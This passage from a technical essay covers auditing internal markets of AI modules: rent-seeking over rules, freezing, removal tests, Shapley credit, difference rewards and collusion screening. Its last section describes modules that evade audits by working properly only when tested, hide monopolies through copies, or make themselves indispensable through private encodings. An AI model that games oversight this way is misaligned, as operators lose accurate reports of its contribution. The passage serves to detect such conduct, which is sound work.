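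The operator can reduce the waste by making the decision less sensitive to spending. In a more general version of Tullock's model, each module's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power *k*, and each spends *k* times the earlier figure. With *k* at one half, the five modules spend 8 each and 40 in total. With *k* at zero, spending has no effect, so no module has a reason to spend. An operator can lower *k* towards zero by basing rule changes on tests that modules cannot influence, instead of on their arguments.

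### Licences in India and Turkey

The form of the waste depends on how an authority hands out the prize. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes three ways governments allocated import licences. Where firms received licences in proportion to their capacity, they built factories they did not need. Where governments divided licences among importers in proportion to their applications, too many small firms entered the business. Where officials decided case by case, firms spent money on trips to the capital, jobs for officials' relatives and bribes.

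Some operating systems give every running process an equal share of the processor. *Markets and Computation* notes that a program can then get more time by starting more processes, which is the computing equivalent of building unneeded capacity. Giving every module an equal vote would similarly lead to useless modules created for their votes.

Krueger estimated that the privileges created by government controls in India were worth 7.3% of national income in 1964, and that import licences made up about 70% of that. In Turkey, she estimated that import licences alone were worth about 15% of national output in 1968. Krueger calls both estimates rough, and they measure the value of the privileges, not the resources people spent competing for them.

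Krueger argues that bribery harms the economy as a whole, even though a bribe only moves money from one person to another. If officials can collect bribes, people will compete to become officials, for example by acquiring qualifications they would not otherwise need. Similarly, if modules can pay a judge for good verdicts, other modules will use turns and computing time trying to become judges.

Krueger also proves that when people compete for import licences, the licences cost an economy more than a tariff that reduces imports by the same amount. An operator could apply this to the limited places in a market. Selling the places, as in Drexler and Miller's storage auction, leaves less to gain from competing for them than if the operator chose who gets them. This is an analogy, since Krueger's model concerns workers who move between farming, trade and the pursuit of licences.

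No one has yet observed this kind of contest over rules in an internal market. In Holland's classifier systems, in Hayek and in the markets of Chang, Gemp and Qi and their colleagues, people set the rules and the modules had no approved way to change them. Rent-seeking through rule changes therefore remains a prediction for these systems. The nearest observed case is Eurisko, whose heuristics could modify the program's code but did not trade with one another.

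### Fixed, evolving and frozen rules

An operator can keep control of the rules, let them evolve with the market, or train the market and then freeze it.

| Arrangement | What can still adapt | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Operator fixes the rules | Modules | Improvements to the rules that the operator does not think of |
| Rules evolve with the market | Modules and rules | A stable standard for judging both |
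| Market learns, then freezes | Nothing after the freeze | Any response to new tasks or to faults found later |

People can still revise the rules that modules are barred from changing. According to *Comparative Ecology*, even Eurisko's protected level evolved in a sense, because Lenat revised it himself and kept the versions that behaved well. Such revision is slow and depends on one person noticing what is wrong. Kwee and colleagues had trouble keeping their version of Hayek stable, which suggests that a first set of rules will often need revision. But while the rules stay fixed, an operator can compare results before and after a change in the population by the same standard.

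Letting the rules evolve might produce a better fee or entry margin than any person would choose. It also lets modules prosper by changing the rules in their favor instead of improving their work. If the reward measure can evolve too, the market's score may keep rising while its answers get worse. An operator who wants rules to adapt should at least prevent modules from changing the ledger or the reward measure.

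Qi and colleagues use the third arrangement. They freeze the population and switch off all payments before the final test, so modules can no longer earn anything through manipulation. Each test task runs on its own copy of the population, so nothing that happens in one test affects another.

The freeze also preserves any faults the population has at that moment. During learning, the do-nothing module D, which bids 61 against a useful module's 60, went bankrupt after blocking four episodes. If the operator freezes the market before D goes bankrupt, D pays nothing for its turns and can block every later task until the operator intervenes.

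The timing of a freeze therefore matters. On the financial benchmark, the score started at 45%, dropped while the market tried out new modules, and reached 60% after 30 training tasks. Freezing during the drop would have left the operator with a worse system than the original. But there were only 20 test questions, so the improvement amounts to three more correct answers.

The MATH results give some idea of how well a frozen population solves problems it has not seen. On the three easiest of the five levels, the Llama population finished at about 55% to 70%. On the hardest level, it rose only from about 10% to 20%. The tests used the same kinds of problem as the training, so they do not show how well the population would handle a different kind of work.

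A compromise is to keep one frozen population in use while a copy continues to learn on recent tasks. The operator would replace the frozen population only if the copy did better on problems that neither had seen. The market would then adapt in steps, though the operator would have to run two populations. Any module that had learned to exploit the rules would have to get past the test on unseen problems before it could affect real work.

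## Auditing a running market

A market can pay the wrong modules even if no module can alter its rules and every payment balances. An operator can check for this with the following audit, preferably on a copy of the market so that the tests do not bankrupt useful modules.

1. Log every payment, along with which modules could have bid and did not.
2. Compare what each module earns with what it contributes to the result.
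3. Compare bids with the external reward that follows them.
4. Measure how much of the wealth and income belongs to one module or family.
5. Add up the balances of modules that may be acting together.
6. Admit test entrants, modules that the operator writes to see how the market treats them.

The log needs to record more than payments because some faults don't show up as payments. In the ring of X and Y, the only trace was that Y could have bid but didn't. The second step is the hardest because the ledger records earnings but not contributions.

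### A ledger of five modules

Suppose a market answers every question correctly and the environment pays 100 each time. In each episode, a router identifies the kind of question, one of two interchangeable calculators works out the answer, a verifier checks it and a writer submits it. The calculators alternate between episodes. The table gives invented averages per episode. Its last column comes from a removal test, in which the operator removes one module, reruns the same tasks and records how much reward the market loses.

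| | Paid | Received | Gain | Reward lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Calculator A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Calculator B | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Verifier | 60 | 65 | 5 | 20 |
| Writer | 65 | 100 | 35 | 100 |
| House | 0 | 10 | 10 | not applicable |

The router earns six times as much as the verifier, although the market does just as well without the router. The router may be a parasite, but the removal test does not prove this. It might save computing time, which the reward does not measure, or it might matter only for a rare kind of question. If one question in 50 needs the router, a test of 20 questions has a 67% chance of including no such question.

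The loss of 20 from removing the verifier also has two possible explanations. The verifier may catch errors in a fifth of the calculations, or the calculators may have stopped checking their own work because the verifier does it for them. Sudden removal measures how much the market depends on the verifier now. The loss might shrink if the calculators had time to take over the checks, as the executors did in Qi and colleagues' science market.

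Earnings don't measure usefulness any better, because they also depend on competition. The verifier earns only 5 partly because the writer has no rival and can buy the last turn for 65.

Random variation also makes a module's effect harder to detect when the market sometimes fails. If the market solves 80% of tasks with a module and 60% without it, an operator needs about 80 tasks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 60% and 55%, the operator needs about 1,500 in each. Running the same tasks in both conditions can reduce these numbers.

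### Crediting modules that can replace each other

If the operator removes either calculator alone, the loss is zero because the other takes over. If the operator removes both, the loss is the full 100, so deleting every module with a zero loss would destroy the market.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging what each module adds over every order in which the modules could join one at a time. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which concerns self-interested language-model agents, shows the calculation for two agents, which can join in only two orders. If the other modules are already present, the first calculator to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each receives the average over the two orders, which is 50.

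For *n* modules, let *v*(*S*) be the average reward when only the modules in the set *S* take part. The Shapley value of module *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of modules in it. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the set, and the first is the share of joining orders in which exactly that set comes before *i*. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive: equal agents receive equal credit, an agent with no effect receives none, and the credits add up to the total.

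Applying the formula to the whole ledger also gives the verifier and writer a share of the credit. Of the 100, 80 requires the writer and at least one calculator, and the other 20 requires the verifier as well.

| | Share of the 80 | Share of the 20 | Shapley value | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Each calculator | 13.3 | 1.7 | 15 | 10 |
| Verifier | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 5 |
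| Writer | 53.3 | 8.3 | 61.7 | 35 |

The writer receives the most because no set of modules earns anything without it, though its work may be easy. *SkillShapley* (2026), which applies the method to the steps of an agent's instructions, warns that removing a middle step can break a whole pipeline, so a large value may reflect "structural necessity rather than step usefulness". If the writer only copies the answer into a form, ordinary software could replace it, as with the only module that could finish a task.

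To calculate exact Shapley values, the operator has to know the reward for all 2ⁿ subsets of modules, a number that doubles with each added module. Five modules have 32 subsets, and the 14 modules in one of Qi and colleagues' science markets would have 16,384. The operator also has to run enough tasks on each subset to get a reliable average reward. *SkillShapley* describes exact values as practical only when there are few steps. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes exact values for small groups and a random sample of joining orders for larger ones. It also subtracts each agent's running cost, so an expensive agent does not receive full credit for the quality it adds. In an internal market, this would lower the value of a router that wastes computing time and raise the value of one that saves it.

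### Difference rewards

An operator could also pay each module according to its removal loss instead of using the loss only as a check. Payments of this kind are called difference rewards. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define one version as

*Dᵢ* = *G*(all actions) − *G*(all actions, with those of *i* set to a fixed value)

where *G* is the performance of the whole system. They tested it on 168 simulated agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar every week. A night with *y* visitors was worth *y* × e^(−*y*/6), which is highest with six visitors and falls as the bar gets crowded.

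If the visitors divide a night's value equally, each receives a positive reward, so an agent still gains by joining a crowded night. With 24 visitors, each receives about 0.018, even though the last to arrive reduces the night's total by about 0.058. Under the difference reward, that visitor receives about −0.058 instead. Averaged over 50 runs, agents with difference rewards reached the best possible total, while agents that shared each night's value equally did worst. Agents that all received the total for the week came between the two. This supports Baum's objection to shared rewards, in a setting with no auctions or payments between agents.

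The method needed little computation here because *G* was a known formula, so Wolpert and colleagues could calculate the effect of an agent's absence without rerunning the week. Their theoretical argument also assumes that an agent's actions do not change what agents in other groups do later. A chain of modules breaks this assumption because each module works on the previous one's output. To measure a module's effect, the operator has to run the task again without it, and the other modules may then write something different.

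Difference rewards also conflict with a conserved currency. In the ledger, the writer would receive 100 and the verifier 20, so the house would have to add 20 to the external reward in every episode. Both calculators would receive nothing and eventually go bankrupt.

Comparing a module with a substitute can tell an operator more than removing it. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a difference reward that compares an agent's action with its average action instead of its absence. An operator could replace the writer with a simple program that submits the calculator's answer. If the reward stayed at 100, the market would need some module to submit answers, but not this writer.

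### Accuracy and cost with language models

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared several ways to divide credit among three language-model agents that answered medical questions, using exact Shapley values as the standard. The paper's own method runs the task once, and a language model then traces each part of the answer that earned marks to the agents whose statements supported it. If one agent supplies the evidence, a second rewrites it and a third writes the answer from the original evidence, the second receives no credit.

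| Method | Agreement with exact ranking (1 is perfect) | Error in credit | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Language model judging the whole record | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Tracing each part of the answer | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

Tracing was more accurate than removal at a quarter of the cost. However, the test had only 50 questions, and its agents worked separately before the system combined their answers. Jiang and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the exact values would be well defined. Modules in a market build on one another's work, which makes credit harder to trace. A language model that traces statements also relies on the text it reads, so a module could write its contribution to look more important than it was.

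*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed to calculate exact credits for seven agents in a share-trading system. Three analysts sent reports to three agents with different outlooks, which advised one trader. A trade required the trader and at least one agent from each of the other two layers. Only 49 of the 128 possible subsets met this condition, so the rest had a value of zero and did not need to be run. Xia and colleagues also saved each agent's output and reused it whenever the same inputs came up. Together, these steps reduced model calls from 448 to 73, and they report that the credits were identical to those from the full calculation. Both savings depend on agents giving the same output for the same input and working in a fixed order, which an auction may change whenever a module is missing.

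One kind of removal test uses less computation by asking the other agents to pretend that one of them is absent. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds a final round to debates between agents, in which each answers again while disregarding one member. In a three-agent debate on general-knowledge questions, removing a strong agent lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 56.8%, and asking the others to disregard that agent lowered it to 52.7%. On school mathematics, removal barely changed accuracy, from 76.1% to 75.7%, but the request to disregard the agent raised it to 81.1%, which made a strong agent look harmful. The models in these debates are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such a request better. A module could also protect an ally by ignoring the request.

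Reading the logs without any further runs is less reliable still. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that language models given the whole record of a failed task named the responsible agent 51% to 55% of the time. They identified the exact step at most 14% of the time, and the best result for finding the step with any method was about 26%. These figures come from older models, but an operator still should not delete a module on such evidence alone.

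### Whether payments already measure contribution

Qi and colleagues argue that the bucket brigade itself can provide this kind of credit. Their Theorem 4 states that if a task's subtasks have no circular dependencies, and modules complete them in an order that respects the dependencies, then a module's payment matches its ordered marginal contribution, apart from a baseline that depends on later work. This contribution is *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), where *S* now contains only the subtasks already complete. They call the result "Shapley-like", but a Shapley value averages over all orders, while this payment reflects only the order that occurred.

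The theorem requires the next winner's bid to equal the value of continuing from the new state. The bids in the ledger do not meet this condition. The router buys the opening turn for 10 and sells the next for 40, although its work does not change what the others can achieve. If both bids had reflected that value, the two prices would have been equal and the router would have gained nothing.

The theorem therefore cannot replace an audit. A monopoly, a bidding ring or a speculative bubble would each move bids away from the value of continuing, so the payments would stop measuring contributions just when the operator needed them to. Qi and colleagues only sketch a proof, and they do not compare payments with removal tests or Shapley values in any of their markets. Such a comparison would be feasible with three or four modules.

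### Prices and concentration

To check prices, the operator can group final bids by size and compare each group with the average reward that followed. In the ledger, the writer bids 65 and receives 100 every time, so the last turn sells for 35 less than it earns, which suggests too little competition. If bids of about 90 led to a correct answer only 60% of the time, the average reward would be 60. Buyers would be overpaying by 30, and the operator should look for inflation or speculation.

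The bids in the ledger total 175 per episode, for a reward of 100. If the total rose to 350 while the reward stayed the same, either bids would be higher or modules would be taking more turns. The average bid per turn would show which had happened. Neither change proves a fault, since harder tasks may need longer chains, but a longer chain that earns no more is a good place to start removal tests.

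The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each participant's share. The five modules' gains in the ledger give 0.29, compared with 0.20 if they all earned the same and 1 if one earned everything. The operator should calculate the index for families as well as modules. If one module holds 60% of the wealth and four others hold 10% each, the index is 0.40. If the rich module then divides its wealth equally among six copies, the index falls to 0.10 for modules but stays at 0.40 for families.

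An auditor cannot tell from a high figure whether the leader deserves its wealth. In one of Qi and colleagues' hardware-design runs, a family of planners reproduced twice and dominated the auction. Qi and colleagues report that wealth went to modules that repeatedly contributed to record-breaking designs. Since the market paid only for new records, some concentration was likely. An auditor could test whether the market needed the family by removing all of its members and giving other planners time to replace them, but the researchers do not report such a test.

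### Screening for collusion

The coalition formula given earlier shows what a suspected group earns from everyone else, but choosing which groups to examine is difficult. Fourteen modules form 91 pairs, so a statistical test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent pairs would flag four or five even if none were colluding. The operator can begin with modules from one family, modules that rarely bid against each other, and the buyers of any turn whose price has suddenly dropped.

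Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, show how such screening can work and where it falls short. They simulated four electricity generators that learned to bid over 100,000 rounds and could not communicate or see one another's bids. They created 18 scenarios by varying demand, the differences in generating costs and whether power lines had limited capacity, then calculated several indicators for each.

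| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Price and profit markup | How far prices and profits exceed those when every generator bids its true cost |
| Price variance | Whether behaviour is stable enough to test |
| Bid correlation | Whether generators bid at similar levels or change their bids together |
| Deviation gain | How much a generator would gain at once by changing its own bid while the others kept theirs |

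A large deviation gain is suspicious because a generator that passes up an immediate profit may be avoiding retaliation, but it may also have failed to learn the better bid.

The markups were modest when the power lines had unlimited capacity and much higher when capacity was limited. But limited lines can also let a generator charge more without cooperation, because customers cannot get enough power from elsewhere. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore ran further tests on three scenarios with limited lines. They forced one generator to bid for its own short-term profit and checked whether the others punished it. They also trained generators with little memory or little weight on future profit, and checked whether repeated short-term competition would leave them worse off.

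In two scenarios, rivals lowered their bids after the forced change, reducing that generator's profit, and later returned to their earlier bids. Both scenarios met all three tests for collusion. The third scenario also had high prices but met none of the tests, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its prices to network limits. Markups had not distinguished it from the other two.

The evidence from the memory test is weaker than the overall result suggests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected prices to fall when generators became short-sighted, but bids did not consistently fall. They counted the test as support because the punishment disappeared. This is reasonable evidence that the punishment depended on memory, but the bids show that much of the markup did not.

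The number of cases the screening missed is also unknown, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not run the behavioural tests on the other 15 scenarios. They left out unstable markets and those where every generator bid at the allowed limit. Such markets are difficult to test, but they might contain collusion.

These bidders represent separate firms selling electricity, while modules in an internal market usually buy turns, so a ring of modules would push prices down instead of up. The operator also lacks a known competitive price, because the researchers knew each generator's true cost but an operator has to estimate the value of a turn from removal tests or forecasts. But an operator can save the state of the whole market and repeat a forced change from that state as often as needed. To test X and Y, the operator could make Y bid 75 for ten episodes and see whether X starts outbidding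 Y for other turns, then stops when Y stays out again.

### Test entrants

A test entrant can show whether a module earns money from its work or only from its position. To test the router, the operator could enter a module that activates at the same time, bids 11 and does nothing. If the calculators still pay 40 for the next turn, they are not paying for the router's work. The operator should try this on many kinds of question, in case the router's work is useful only for some.

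An operator can test for a lack of competition by adding a capable rival. If modules choose their own bids, a second writer should push the price of the last turn from 65 towards 100, and the verifier that sells the turn would earn more. If the price stays at 65, the two writers may be cooperating, or the second may be less capable than the operator thought. Running the second writer alone in place of the first would help the operator tell which explanation is right.

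The guaranteed trial in *Economy of Minds* is convenient for such tests but gives only one observation. The operator also has to supply the entrant's money. Unless the test runs on a copy of the market, that money can keep a parasite in the market after the entrant has gone.

### Modules that recognise the audit

A module could do its job only when it is being tested. Suppose the verifier checks audited tasks, which make up one in 20, and approves the rest without reading them. Removal tests would still show a loss of 20, but its average contribution across all tasks would be 1. The operator could catch this by comparing success rates, since audited tasks would always succeed and ordinary ones only 80% of the time. The operator could also replay ordinary tasks from saved states, with nothing in the prompt to mark them as tests. The published accounts of Hayek and of the markets of Chang,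 Gemp and Qi and their colleagues describe no module doing this. The closest observed case is the seller in Agrawal and colleagues' double auction that planned a message to avoid suspicion.

A module could also split its earnings among copies. This lowers a concentration index calculated over individual modules, and it hides a monopoly from removal tests, because each copy can replace the others. It can also increase a family's Shapley credit. If calculator A adds one copy and the other modules stay fixed, the three calculators receive 33.3 each, so A's family receives 66.7 instead of 50. Qi and colleagues' program already creates such families by copying rich modules, but nobody has reported a module in these markets that made copies to deceive an audit. An auditor who recorded ancestry and removed whole families could detect copies that the program made, but not two unrelated modules that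 had agreed to share work.

The third tactic is for a module to make itself needed. The verifier might record its results in a private code that the writer learns to depend on, so that removing the verifier causes a loss of 100 instead of 20. Something similar happened in Kwee and colleagues' maze, where one module came to depend on a bit that was irrelevant to its move. Jiang and colleagues found that corrupting the output of an agent that contributed little could still bring down a whole system. In neither case did a module create the dependence on purpose, and that it would do so remains a prediction. The operator can test for such dependence by leaving the module out while the others adapt or new ones replace it. If the loss starts at 100 and later settles at 20, most of the initial loss came from the dependence and not from the missing checks.
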